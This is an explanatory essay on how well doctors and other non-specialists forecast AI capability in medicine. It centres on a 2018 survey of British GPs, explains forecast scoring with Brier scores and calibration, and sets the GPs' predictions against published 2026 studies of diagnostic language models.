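# Expert forecasts of AI capability: how they have fared, and how far to trust doctors and other non-specialists

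## What is being forecast, who forecasts it, and how a forecast is scored

A forecast of AI capability is a claim about what software will be able to do by some future date. Such forecasts matter most to institutions that must make commitments years ahead, such as medical schools. Students who enter medical school in 2026 will still be practising in the 2060s. The school has to decide now how many hours they spend on reading X-rays, on drug doses and on talking to frightened patients, and the right split depends partly on which of these tasks software will have taken over by then. Doctors are the obvious people to ask, because they know the work and the school already employs many of them.

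Doctors are domain experts here, meaning people who are skilled in the work an AI system might do but have no training in machine learning (the techniques by which software learns from examples). It is an open question whether that skill equips them to forecast AI capability, and the question is hard to address until the school decides what to ask them.

### Capability, help in practice and adoption

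"Will AI read chest X-rays?" could be a question about capability, help in practice, or adoption. Capability is what a system can do when tested under stated conditions. Help in practice is how much the system improves the results of people who use it for real work. Adoption is how widely hospitals use the system and what happens to jobs as a result. The evidence on chest X-rays suggests that each of these does not necessarily lead to the next.

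Chest X-ray studies illustrate the first subject of forecasts, capability. *Diagnostic effect of artificial intelligence solution for referable thoracic abnormalities* tested a commercial system on X-rays from 6,006 patients, looking for three kinds of abnormality. It measured performance by AUC, roughly the chance that a reader ranks a random abnormal image above a random normal one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The system reached 0.867. Twelve physicians working unaided averaged 0.861, but on a sample of only 230 images, so one can conclude only that the two were about level. With the system's help the same physicians rose to 0.886, so software no better than they were still improved their performance. *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis* describes a contest that gives weaker evidence of the same benefit. In it, 111 radiologists scored a little higher and read much faster with AI,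 but they always read the AI-assisted images second, so practice may explain part of the gain.

An AI system can also be capable without helping the people who use it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists an AI system's predictions and found no improvement on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated the software's reading and their own as independent evidence. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can unlearn these mistakes, a hospital should usually give a case to either the radiologist or the software, and rarely to both. That advice only makes sense if the software can handle some cases alone. The effect of assistance also varies widely between radiologists. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance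 on radiologists*, analysed 140 radiologists on 15 diagnostic tasks and found that the effect on an individual's error ranged from 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better on a 100-point scale. Neither years of experience, nor specialising in chest imaging, nor previous use of AI tools predicted who gained.

Software can help the radiologist without helping the patient. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, by Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, reports the LungIMPACT trial, which tested software that picked out abnormal X-rays for radiologists to read first. The trial covered 93,326 X-rays in five NHS trusts, which run England's public hospitals. Radiologists reported sooner, but diagnosis was not clearly faster because patients then waited for CT scans and clinic appointments as before, according to Patient Safety Learning's *AI found to not speed up lung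 cancer diagnosis*. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with the software and 46 without, a difference that could easily be chance. UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, points out that the researchers tested only prioritisation and left the rest of the care pathway alone. A hospital that reorganised its clinics around the software might do better.

Adoption can go ahead whatever the trials show. In the UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*, an NHS clinical director looks forward to using such tools at all NHS trusts, and the head of a lung cancer charity credits them with faster reporting and faster diagnosis. LungIMPACT supports only the claim of faster reporting. Employment is even further removed from what the software can do. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that computers would replace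 radiologists within five years, but Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology* reports that the number of radiologists is growing steadily. His prediction was badly wrong about employment, but it would score much better if judged on what software can find in an image.

### Who makes the forecasts

Domain experts know what their job involves, including the parts that outsiders overlook. Agarwal's team found that radiologists performed better when they had contextual information, which the AI system lacked, but not when they were given the AI's predictions. A radiologist could have told a programmer beforehand that contextual information matters in reading an X-ray. The family doctors who answered a 2018 British survey about the future of their own work had this kind of knowledge.

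AI specialists research or build machine-learning systems. They know which methods are in development, what has recently started to work, and how performance has responded to more data and computing power. Many of them have never seen how a clinic runs day to day. *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, suggests that people who are optimistic about the field are more likely to join it. This selection effect would make specialists' forecast dates earlier.

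Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts in scored tournaments. The name comes from a contest that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. The psychologist Philip Tetlock co-led the winning team. Superforecasters mostly contribute a method. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock describes training people to start from a comparison class, which means they first ask how often similar things have happened and then consider the case in hand. For a new diagnostic tool, that might mean looking up how long earlier tools took to reach most hospitals.

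Members of the public may know little about radiology or machine learning, but they are the patients, and some of them know whether they would accept a machine's reading of their lung scan, which is relevant to forecasting adoption. Their forecasts can also serve as a baseline for judging the experts' forecasts. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, suggests asking broadly educated people the same questions as the experts. If the experts do no better, their expertise has not improved the forecast.

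In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had specialists and superforecasters debate threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. Neither group materially changed the other's views. A planner will often have to choose between forecasts that disagree even after such debate.

### Turning an opinion into a forecast that someone can score

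"AI will transform radiology" is an opinion that nobody can score. A forecast needs a resolution criterion, the observable fact that settles whether it came true. Muehlhauser gives old examples of forecasts with and without a clear criterion. A 1972 forecast that atmospheric CO2 would be 380 parts per million by 2000 can be checked against measurements. A 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would arrive between 1972 and 1988 is harder to score, because it left open how accurate "reliable" is. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) use a check they call the clairvoyance test. A question passes if someone who sees the future perfectly could answer it without asking what it meant.

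"Software will read chest X-rays as well as a radiologist by 2030" fails this test. This version comes much closer to passing: "By the end of 2030, a peer-reviewed study will report a system whose AUC for lung nodules is higher than the average of at least ten qualified radiologists on the same images." Without "on the same images", a forecaster could claim success from a comparison like the one above, which used different sets of images.

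The forecaster then states a probability. Surveys often ask for a year instead, and their results can be confusing because "median" has two meanings. One person's median is the year by which she thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened, while a panel's median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted by date. Suppose five doctors are asked when software will meet the criterion, and they answer 2029, 2033, 2040, 2065 and never. The panel's median is 2040. "Never" can't be averaged with a date, which is one reason surveys report medians. But a headline that gives only "2040" leaves out that two of the five expected it by 2033 and one did not expect it at all.

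Once the date has passed, the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the forecasts.

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - x_i)^2$$

Here $f_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, and $x_i$ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Say one doctor gives the X-ray forecast 10%, another gives it 60%, and the thing happens. The first scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 and the second (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16. A person who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time, whatever happens, so an average worse than 0.25 means that the forecaster would have done better to shrug. (Some publications use Brier's original version, which counts the "yes" and the "no" separately and so doubles all these figures.)

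Because the Brier score squares the error, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a doctor privately believes that the chance of an event is 30%. If she says 30%, her expected score is 0.21, where lower is better. If she says 0% to avoid looking credulous, it is 0.30. But the Brier score does not penalize misplaced certainty very heavily. If the event happens, a colleague who said 1% scores 0.98, not much worse than the 0.81 of one who said 10%. Tetlock and his co-authors recommend a logarithmic score when the main worry is missing a rare disaster, because it separates those two forecasts sharply.

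A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance should happen. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts, so one bad guess doesn't show that a doctor is miscalibrated. A perfectly calibrated forecaster can still be useless. In the study by Tetlock and colleagues, forecasters judged which countries would become declared nuclear powers, and over 25 years that came true for 5 of 42 questions. Someone who knew that rate in advance and answered 12% for every country would have had excellent calibration without knowing which countries were more likely to become nuclear powers.

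The same example shows why a score means little without a baseline forecast, a simple rule that a forecaster should be able to beat. On those 42 questions, the rule "nothing changes" scores 0.12 (five misses, each scoring 1, divided by 42). That looks far better than 0.25, but the rule takes no knowledge to apply. The other common baseline is "the trend continues". On radiologists' jobs, "no change" came closer than Hinton's forecast.

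Professionals, including doctors, find baselines harder to beat than they expect. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) cites a review of 136 studies, most of them in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared clinicians' judgement with a mechanical formula. The formula did better in 63 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference.

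### Where forecasting skill comes from

Daniel Kahneman had spent his career studying the failures of intuition, and Gary Klein its successes, among fire commanders for instance. They were surprised to find that they agreed on when to trust it. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the person must have had long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could spot a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though they could not at first explain how. Misleading feedback is worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions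 come true.

They also stress that experts, including physicians, are skilled at some tasks and poor at others, and can't reliably tell which are which. Their confidence is therefore poor evidence that they are right. A doctor who is excellent at diagnosis, perhaps after learning from thousands of cases, may sound just as confident when predicting what software will do in 2046.

Over almost twenty years, Tetlock collected and scored political forecasts from experts, about 29,000 of them from 284 people according to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014). Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that a typical question offered three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote that the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that predicted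 more of the same. Good and bad forecasters differed in their style of thinking, not in their qualifications or access to secret information. "Hedgehogs", who applied one big idea to every subject and were very sure of themselves, did worse than random guessing, while "foxes", who drew on many sources and often said "however", did better than guessing and sometimes better than the simple rule. Formal statistical models did better than all the experts.

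People often retell this as proof that experts know no more than a chimpanzee throwing darts, an image that Tetlock helped to spread but has since disowned as a reading of his data. Expertise can improve long-range forecasts in some subjects, so Kahneman and Klein now seem to have gone too far when they took his results to mean that long-term political forecasting is impossible. When the 25-year forecasts in his files came due in 2022, specialists in nuclear proliferation had done better than other educated forecasters on nuclear questions, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 across all horizons. On changes to national borders, the specialists did no better than the others (0.097 against 0.092). The samples were tiny, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the researchers had deliberately picked things that change slowly. It would be rash to assume that AI is more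 like nuclear proliferation than like borders, or much like either.

People who make twenty-year forecasts rarely find out how they did. Weather forecasters, who are among the best calibrated of all professions, see the result the next day and try again. A doctor who makes a twenty-year forecast about software at 40 gets one result, at 60, when the technology she was reasoning about is long gone. She can't learn much from earlier forecasters either, because so many old long-range forecasts are too vague to score. AI specialists get better feedback over short horizons, because every few months they see whether the next system did what they expected, but at twenty years they and superforecasters have the same problem as the doctor. The questions on which superforecasters earned their title generally looked more than a month but less than a year ahead, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good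 forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. A forecast for 2046 therefore looks at least twenty times further ahead than those questions did.

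## Establishing what the expert claimed: the 2018 survey of British GPs

In June 2018, 720 British general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) told researchers whether they thought technology would ever replace them at parts of their job. Blease, Bernstein and colleagues (2018) published the answers in *Computerization and the future of primary care* and believed theirs was the first survey of doctors' views on how technology would affect their own specialty. The survey makes a good worked example because the GPs knew the work, the questions named particular tasks and many of the answers came with a date. Most GPs said roughly that AI would never diagnose patients as well as they do, but the differences between that summary and their actual answers matter when scoring their forecasts.

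### What the researchers asked

The researchers invited 1,474 GPs, chosen at random from an online network to which 87% of the UK's GPs belonged. They offered £10 in shopping vouchers, and 720 GPs (49%) responded within a week. Men made up 55% of respondents, compared with 47% of the profession, and GPs with an interest in the subject may have been more likely to respond. Otherwise the group looked much like British GPs as a whole. With 720 people the sampling error is only a few percentage points, so the wording of the questions is a bigger concern than the sample.

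The researchers asked each GP about six tasks: reaching diagnoses, making prognoses (predicting the course of an illness), deciding when to refer a patient, drawing up personalised treatment plans, providing empathic care, and documentation such as updating medical records. For each task, GPs rated how likely it was that future technology would be able to "fully replace and not merely aid" human doctors, performing the task "as well as or better than the average GP". They could answer extremely unlikely, unlikely, likely or extremely likely. The researchers left out "don't know" because busy people tend to tick it to save effort. As a result, a GP who had never thought about the matter looks the same in the data as one with a settled view.

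Blease and her colleagues point out that they asked whether technology would have the capacity to replace GPs, not whether it would actually replace them. A GP who expected software to diagnose better than she could by 2030, but also expected every patient to refuse it, should have ticked "likely". The phrase "fully replace" sets a high standard, since it excludes a program that does nine-tenths of the work while a doctor checks the rest. But the comparison is with "the average GP", which is an easier standard to meet than the best specialist in the hospital.

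Only the GPs who answered "likely" or "extremely likely" went on to a second question about how soon technology would have this capacity. The published percentages for that question are easy to misread because they leave out everyone else. For example, 35% of the GPs who thought replacement in diagnosis likely expected it within ten years, but that was 82 of all 720 GPs, or 11%. The table below uses all 720 as the base for every figure.

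| Task | Unlikely ever | Likely at some time | Likely, within 10 years (by mid-2028) | Likely, within 25 years (by mid-2043) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 68% (489) | 32% (231) | 11% (82) | 25% (183) |
| Prognoses | 47% (340) | 53% (380) | 26% (187) | 45% (325) |
| Referrals | 62% (444) | 38% (276) | 22% (160) | 33% (239) |
| Treatment plans | 61% (441) | 39% (279) | 22% (158) | 33% (240) |
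| Empathic care | 94% (680) | 6% (40) | 1.5% (11) | 3.5% (25) |
| Documentation | 20% (142) | 80% (578) | 64% (458) | 77% (553) |

"Unlikely" and "likely" here include the "extremely" answers. The dates for empathic care come from only 40 people, so they mean very little.

The GPs' scepticism about software varied by task. A large majority expected it to take over their record-keeping, most of them within a decade, and they split almost evenly on prognosis. On diagnosis, 68% thought software was unlikely to match the average GP, but a quarter of all GPs expected it to do so within 25 years, well inside the career of a student who was starting medical school at the time.

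### Why 11% of GPs is not an 11% chance

The 11% in the table is the share of GPs who expected software to match them at diagnosis by 2028. It can't be read as an 11% chance, because no GP gave a probability and the same share is consistent with very different beliefs about how likely that outcome was.

When asked whether software will ever match the average GP at diagnosis, 231 GPs said this was likely and 489 said it was unlikely. If "likely" means any probability above 50% and "unlikely" any probability below it, the average probability across the 720 GPs could be anywhere from about 16% to about 66%. It would be about 16% if the 231 all meant barely more than 50% and the 489 all meant zero, and about 66% if the 231 were certain and the 489 all meant just under 50%. So we can't tell from the survey whether GPs, on average, thought this more likely than not.

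The answers about dates are an even worse guide to what GPs believed. A GP who ticked "unlikely" might still have seen a 20% chance of it happening by 2028, but the survey didn't ask her about dates, so she counts as a no in the ten-year figure. A GP who ticked "likely" and then "5–10 years" counts as a yes, though he may have thought the odds only slightly better than even. These errors bias the ten-year figure in opposite directions, and there is no way to tell which is larger.

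What a GP meant by "unlikely" also affects the scoring. If software does meet the standard, a GP who ticked "unlikely" and meant 40% gets a Brier score of 0.36, which is a mild miss. One who meant 2% gets 0.96, which is nearly the worst possible score.

The survey does show which side of 50% the typical GP was on. Most GPs thought full replacement less likely than not for diagnosis, referral, treatment plans and empathic care. Most thought it more likely than not for documentation, as did a bare majority for prognosis. Because the question asked whether replacement would "ever" happen, there is no date at which the 68% who thought it unlikely for diagnosis could be proved right, though they will have been on the wrong side of 50% if software matches the average GP at that task. Only the minority who expected replacement had to name a period, so only their forecasts could fail by a deadline.

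### Why the GPs were doubtful

The questionnaire ended with a box for comments, which 66 of the 720 GPs filled in. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Primary Care* (Blease, Kaptchuk and colleagues, 2019) analyses these comments. The commenters were older than the rest (83% were 45 or over, against 48%), and many complained about understaffing. But their answers on the six tasks did not differ detectably from everyone else's, so their reasons may be fairly typical.

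On empathy, some GPs wrote that machines can't pick up the subtleties of human communication, a factual claim that better machines could refute. Others had a deeper objection, and one of them wrote that the "doctor is the drug", meaning that patients get better partly because an experienced person who has looked after them for years is paying attention to them. If that is right, a program could produce kinder words than any GP and still not provide the care. Comparing the wording of replies wouldn't test this objection. Researchers would have to find out whether patients do worse over months or years when a machine does the comforting.

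The argument from clinical judgement seems to me the strongest. It starts from the fact that patients don't arrive with their findings already listed.

One GP pointed out that the same person can score a symptom 1 out of 10 today and 10 out of 10 tomorrow. Somebody has to decide what to ask, which answers to believe and what the patient has left out. Much of this hard work has already been done when a program receives a tidy written case. This argument can be tested, because it implies that software will do a good deal worse with live patients than with written cases.

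Another GP attributed clinical judgement to a "6th sense". This resembles the skill of the neonatal nurses who could spot an infection before they could explain how. Software that follows written rules could not reproduce such a skill, but software that learns from examples would have less difficulty, provided that the data include whatever the doctor senses.

GPs also argued that good care depends on what the patient values. Patients differ in the risks they will accept, so a treatment plan is partly a negotiation, and often the GP should listen and prescribe nothing. A program could recommend the treatment with the best average result and be wrong for a particular patient. One can reply that GPs find out what patients want by asking them, and software can ask too. Researchers could test whether it asks well enough.

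The comments also show that the GPs interpreted the question differently. The researchers deliberately kept "analyze patient information to reach diagnoses" broad, and they accept that critics could call it vague, since it leaves unclear whether the task includes getting the information from the patient. The GPs who doubted that a machine could take a proper history evidently thought it did. Others wondered whether patients would accept the technology, which is a question about adoption. So the 68% in the diagnosis row probably mixes several claims.

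A few GPs disagreed with the majority. One expected medicine to be unrecognisable in 25 years. Another thought technology and non-medical staff could easily replace GPs, and blamed colleagues' "Luddite working practices" for his or her burnout.

Blease and her co-authors were struck that GPs expected software to take over their paperwork but not the rest of their job. They wondered how objective such forecasts were and suggested that GPs had not kept up with research on medical AI, though they acknowledged having no evidence for this. The survey gives only weak grounds for suspecting self-interest. Neither burnout nor job satisfaction was associated with any particular view of the technology, and 97% of the GPs thought the country had too few GPs to meet demand, so they had little reason to fear for their jobs. Paperwork may also simply be easier to automate than the rest of their work.

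### How other groups answered

Researchers have since given versions of the questionnaire to three other groups. *Artificial intelligence and the future of psychiatry* (Doraiswamy, Blease and Bodner, 2020) reports a 2019 survey of 791 psychiatrists in 22 countries about ten psychiatric tasks. For *Computerization of the Work of General Practitioners* (2023), Blease, Kharko and colleagues asked final-year medical students in Ireland about the six GP tasks in 2019 and 2020, and 252 replied. For *Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health Care* (2026), Alsalman adapted the psychiatrists' questionnaire for doctors in Saudi Arabia and collected 100 responses in late 2025, two-thirds of them from family doctors. The table shows the percentage of each group who thought full replacement was likely at some point. The psychiatrists' figures come from the slides for Doraiswamy's 2019 talk, *AI and the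 Future of Psychiatry*.

| Task | UK GPs, 2018 | Irish students, 2019–20 | Psychiatrists, 2019 | Saudi doctors, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 32% | 37% | 54% | 58% |
| Prognoses | 53% | 55% | 51% | 57% |
| Referrals | 38% | 49% | 45% | 45% |
| Treatment plans | 39% | 36% | 47% | 48% |
| Empathic care | 6% | 6% | 17% | 24% |
| Documentation | 80% | 86% | 75% | 79% |
| Number of answer options | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

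The students are the best comparison for the GPs because they answered almost identical questions. The two groups mostly agree on whether replacement would ever be possible, but differ on when. Of the students who thought replacement in prognosis likely, 21% expected it within ten years, against 49% of the GPs. The wording can't explain that gap, so it must come from differences between the groups or from how the researchers recruited them (lecturers handed the students paper forms after compulsory classes at three medical schools). Younger GPs also tended to give later dates than older ones for diagnosis, prognosis and referral.

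The students' caution probably didn't come from knowing more about the technology, since four in ten had never heard of machine learning. Blease and colleagues suspect optimism bias, the tendency to believe that bad things will happen to other people. As support, they note that students planning to enter general practice or internal medicine expected AI to change GPs' work less than students planning to enter other specialties did. Optimism bias would explain that difference, but so would the future GPs having paid more attention to what GPs do.

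The psychiatrists seem much more confident in software than the GPs: 54% thought replacement likely for diagnosis, against 32% of GPs. The questionnaire may partly explain the gap. The psychiatrists had six options, and the researchers counted "somewhat likely" as likely. The GPs didn't have that option, so those who leaned only slightly towards replacement may have chosen "unlikely". The psychiatrists also rated interviewing patients and examining their mental state as separate tasks, for which fewer thought replacement likely (42% and 33%). They could therefore express doubts about history-taking there and judge diagnosis on its own, while the GPs had to fit everything into one answer. But the extra options can't explain the whole pattern, because the psychiatrists were slightly less confident than the GPs about documentation. To separate the effect of the questionnaire from that of the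 respondents, researchers would have to assign the two versions at random to doctors of the same kind.

The Saudi doctors used the same six-point scale as the psychiatrists, and their answers were similar, even though chatbots had come into general use in the six years between the surveys. On most tasks the two groups were within about ten percentage points of each other, which is roughly the margin of error for a sample of 100 (Alsalman had aimed for at least 384). The main exception was detecting suicidal thoughts, where 48% of the psychiatrists but only 8% of the Saudi doctors thought replacement likely. That gap is too large to be due to chance, and the task was essentially the same, so differences in the respondents or their circumstances must explain most of it. Alsalman cites the need for clear accountability when a patient's life is at risk and the cultural sensitivity of suicide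 in Saudi Arabia.

Saudi doctors who already used AI tools rated replacement as more likely than non-users did, averaging 3.35 against 2.85 on the six-point scale. Alsalman takes this as a sign that hands-on experience teaches doctors what the tools can do. But doctors who expect a lot from AI may equally be the first to try it, and a survey taken at a single point in time can't distinguish the two explanations.

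### A panel of specialists with a different question

Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2020), in *US primary care in 2029*, asked a panel of health informaticians for forecasts. Health informaticians design and study the software and data systems used in medicine, so their expertise falls between that of doctors and AI specialists. The study was a Delphi survey, in which panel members answer anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. Thirteen people completed the final rounds, and seven of them had medical degrees. The researchers told them to predict what would happen by 2029, not what they would like to happen.

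The panel expected AI to make diagnosis more accurate and doctors to use it routinely for that purpose. It did not expect AI to reduce the burden of documentation, which it rated at 3.6 on a scale where 4 means no change and 1 a great decrease. Blease and colleagues contrast this with the GPs' optimism, since 64% of them had expected technology to be able to take over documentation within ten years. Both forecasts could turn out to be right, because the GPs were predicting what technology would be able to do, while the informaticians were predicting how much it would help in practice. Software might become able to write notes as well as any GP without reducing the burden, if hospitals are slow to buy it or insurers respond by demanding longer notes.

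The panel's longest-range forecast came from a badly framed question. Members rated their agreement with a statement that primary care doctors had a 90% chance of being obsolete in 100 years. They disagreed, and the researchers concluded that the panel expected these doctors not to be obsolete by then. That doesn't follow, because someone who put the chance at 70% would also disagree with the statement but would still expect the doctors to be obsolete.

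### Turning a professional opinion into a claim that can be scored

One of the British GPs wrote that technology cannot replace doctors. Nobody can score that claim as worded, but a planner who can still talk to the expert can usually get a scorable version in a few minutes.

1. Find the original words and the original numbers. Summaries go wrong even in careful papers. The abstract of the GP survey gives 261 as the number who expected software to handle documentation within ten years, when the true figure is 458, because it leaves out the 197 who said within four years. The Irish paper's abstract has 127 students expecting GPs' work to change little or not at all in 25 years, and its results section has the same 127 expecting moderate or extreme change.

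2. Find out whether the claim is about capability, help in practice or adoption. A useful question is: "If software could do this but patients refused to use it, would you have been right?" A GP who says yes is forecasting adoption.

3. Reduce the job to a task with a clear beginning and end. For diagnosis, that means saying whether the software has to question the patient itself or receives a history that a doctor has taken.

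4. Name the people the software has to match, the cases on which they compete, and who decides which answers are correct.

5. Set several dates and ask for a probability at each one. Ask everybody, including people who think it will never happen. In the questionnaire for the Irish students, which Blease (2022) published as *Machine Learning and Medicine*, anyone who ticked "unlikely" skipped the question about dates, so the sceptics' views on timing are lost.

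6. Read the finished claim back and ask whether it is what the expert meant. If she says that it misses the point of her job, go back to the third step, because she may know something about the task that the claim leaves out.

The GP's remark might become: "By the end of June 2028, a peer-reviewed study will report that software questioned patients without a clinician's help and named the correct diagnosis at least as often as the average of fifty practising GPs who saw the same patients. Independent doctors who do not know which diagnoses came from the software will decide what was correct after six months of follow-up." The planner then asks for the probability of the same thing by 2033 and 2043. A GP who means "never" can answer 0% each time.

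## Scoring the doctors' forecasts against what AI systems can do in 2026

In published tests, software now diagnoses written cases better than the doctors it is compared with. But the British GPs' doubts in 2018 were mostly about work with live patients, where there is less evidence and it favours the GPs more. The table gives a verdict on each of the six tasks, alongside the share of GPs who thought it unlikely that software could ever fully replace doctors at that task.

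| Task | GPs who said "unlikely ever" | Verdict, autumn 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 68% | Reached only on written cases | Software beat doctors on emergency records, but with live patients the doctors had seen its answers |
| Prognoses | 47% | Cannot be judged | Raters scored how prognoses read, not whether they came true |
| Referrals | 62% | Cannot be judged | Software matched doctors in simulated triage, which is only part of the task |
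| Treatment plans | 61% | Reached only on written cases | Software was far ahead on five written cases, but its plans for real patients were less practical |
| Empathic care | 94% | Not reached | Doctors scored well ahead in simulated video consultations |
| Documentation | 20% | Reached only on written cases | With real patients, software has helped clinicians to write notes and has not replaced them |

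### What counts as matching a GP

The standard, taken from the GPs' questionnaire, is that software must do the whole task as well as the average GP, without a doctor's help. "Reached" means software met this standard in a study with real patients, and the doctors it was compared with had not seen its answers. "Reached only on written cases" means software matched or beat doctors when both worked from information somebody else had collected. "Not reached" means doctors did better than software and a written case can't substitute for the task. "Cannot be judged" means the available comparisons measure something other than what the GPs were asked about.

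These verdicts lag behind the technology because medical studies take a year or two to appear. The most important one below tested a model from 2024. So "not reached" means that the published evidence doesn't show that AI has the forecast ability, and a newer system may already be better.

Doctors can fairly object to most of the headlines about AI beating them. In a written case, somebody has already examined the patient, asked the questions and decided what to write down, and nobody has to answer for a mistake. A kind sentence on a screen is also not the same as looking after someone. How well these objections hold up depends on the task, except for the one about responsibility, which applies about equally to all six. Eastern Eye's *AI does better than doctors at diagnosing emergencies, finds new study* reports experts' concern that there are no clear rules on who is responsible when AI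 gets a case wrong. That is a serious obstacle to adoption, but the GPs were forecasting capability, and unclear rules don't make a diagnosis less accurate. The question of responsibility does affect the evidence indirectly, because researchers who test software on real patients keep a doctor watching.

### Diagnosis

The most persuasive result on written records comes from Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. They picked 76 patients at random from the emergency department of a Boston hospital and gave the text of each patient's record to two experienced doctors and to OpenAI's o1, a large language model (LLM), the type of system behind current chatbots. The doctors and the model each listed possible diagnoses at three moments, using only what the record contained by then. Two other doctors scored the lists without being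 told who had written them, and they could almost never tell. The table shows how often each list contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Stage | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by the emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead over the better doctor shrank from nine patients on arrival to two on admission, and the researchers found statistically significant differences only at the first two stages. Two doctors are also a tiny sample of the profession, and both had to diagnose patients they couldn't see.

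These were real notes, so the usual complaint that teaching cases are tidied up applies less here. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, makes this point in KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026), but he doubts the model would have done so well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. A nurse or doctor had still met each patient and written down what mattered. The researchers call the emergency experiment a proof of concept, because emergency staff mostly have to decide how urgent a case is and where the patient should go, and the exact diagnosis can often wait.

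The researchers' claims became more modest between preprint and publication. The preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), claimed superhuman performance in every experiment. The published version drops "superhuman" from its title and abstract, and acknowledges that the model did not always clearly improve on earlier models, for example at listing the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss.

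Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, simulates a panel of clinical experts and works through each case step by step, choosing tests itself. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) gives its accuracy as 83% on complex cases, and Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026) reports that this was more than twice the accuracy of general physicians. The system also chose tests with lower estimated costs, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026). The result has passed peer review, but it comes from a simulation, and complex cases are not representative of a GP's usual work. A generalist who struggles with them may still be very good at handling common complaints such as coughs, rashes and back pain.

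Narrow tests have the opposite weakness. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* describes MIRA, a system that agreed with the hospital's discharge diagnosis in 88.9% of 574 cases, all drawn from eight diseases. MIRA got 98.6% of the appendicitis cases right but only 72.4% of the pneumonia cases, and a GP is more likely to have to distinguish pneumonia from a trivial illness than appendicitis.

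The closest thing to a test of the GPs' forecast took place in a Boston primary care clinic in 2025. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had Google's AMIE, an LLM-based system for medical conversations, question patients by text chat up to five days before an urgent appointment. They analysed the 98 patients who completed both the chat and the appointment. Eight weeks later, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's answers reviewed the patients' charts to establish the correct diagnoses. AMIE listed the correct diagnosis, or one very close to it, among its first seven suggestions for 90% of patients, among its first three for 75%, and first for 56%. Other doctors compared AMIE's lists with those of the patients' own clinicians, without knowing which was which, and found no significant difference in quality.

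AMIE managed this without examining anyone, which is impressive. But the clinicians received the chat transcript, with AMIE's suggested diagnoses, before they saw the patient. About a quarter of those who returned a survey said they had not had a chance to look at it, so most of the others probably had. Their lists may be partly AMIE's work. AMIE may also have influenced the final diagnoses used for scoring. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on the judgement of clinicians, many of whom had read AMIE's suggestions. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat lower, but still high, for the 46 patients whose diagnosis was confirmed by a test. The researchers also excluded emergencies, pregnancies and mental health problems, accepted only patients with a single complaint, and had a doctor monitor every chat. Repeating the study without showing clinicians the transcript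 would come close to settling the question.

The GPs' strongest argument in 2018 implies that software should do worse with live patients than with written cases. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested a very similar claim in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). They gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 British adults, who had to work out what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

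When the researchers gave the three models the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. When a person described the scenario in conversation, the models mentioned one in only 66% to 73% of cases. The people using them then named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly less often than the control group. The first drop supports the GPs' forecasts. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 users left out important information in their first message, and only seven of those added more symptoms later. The second drop shows how much the models help people in practice, since the model had often given a right answer that the user didn't pick out.

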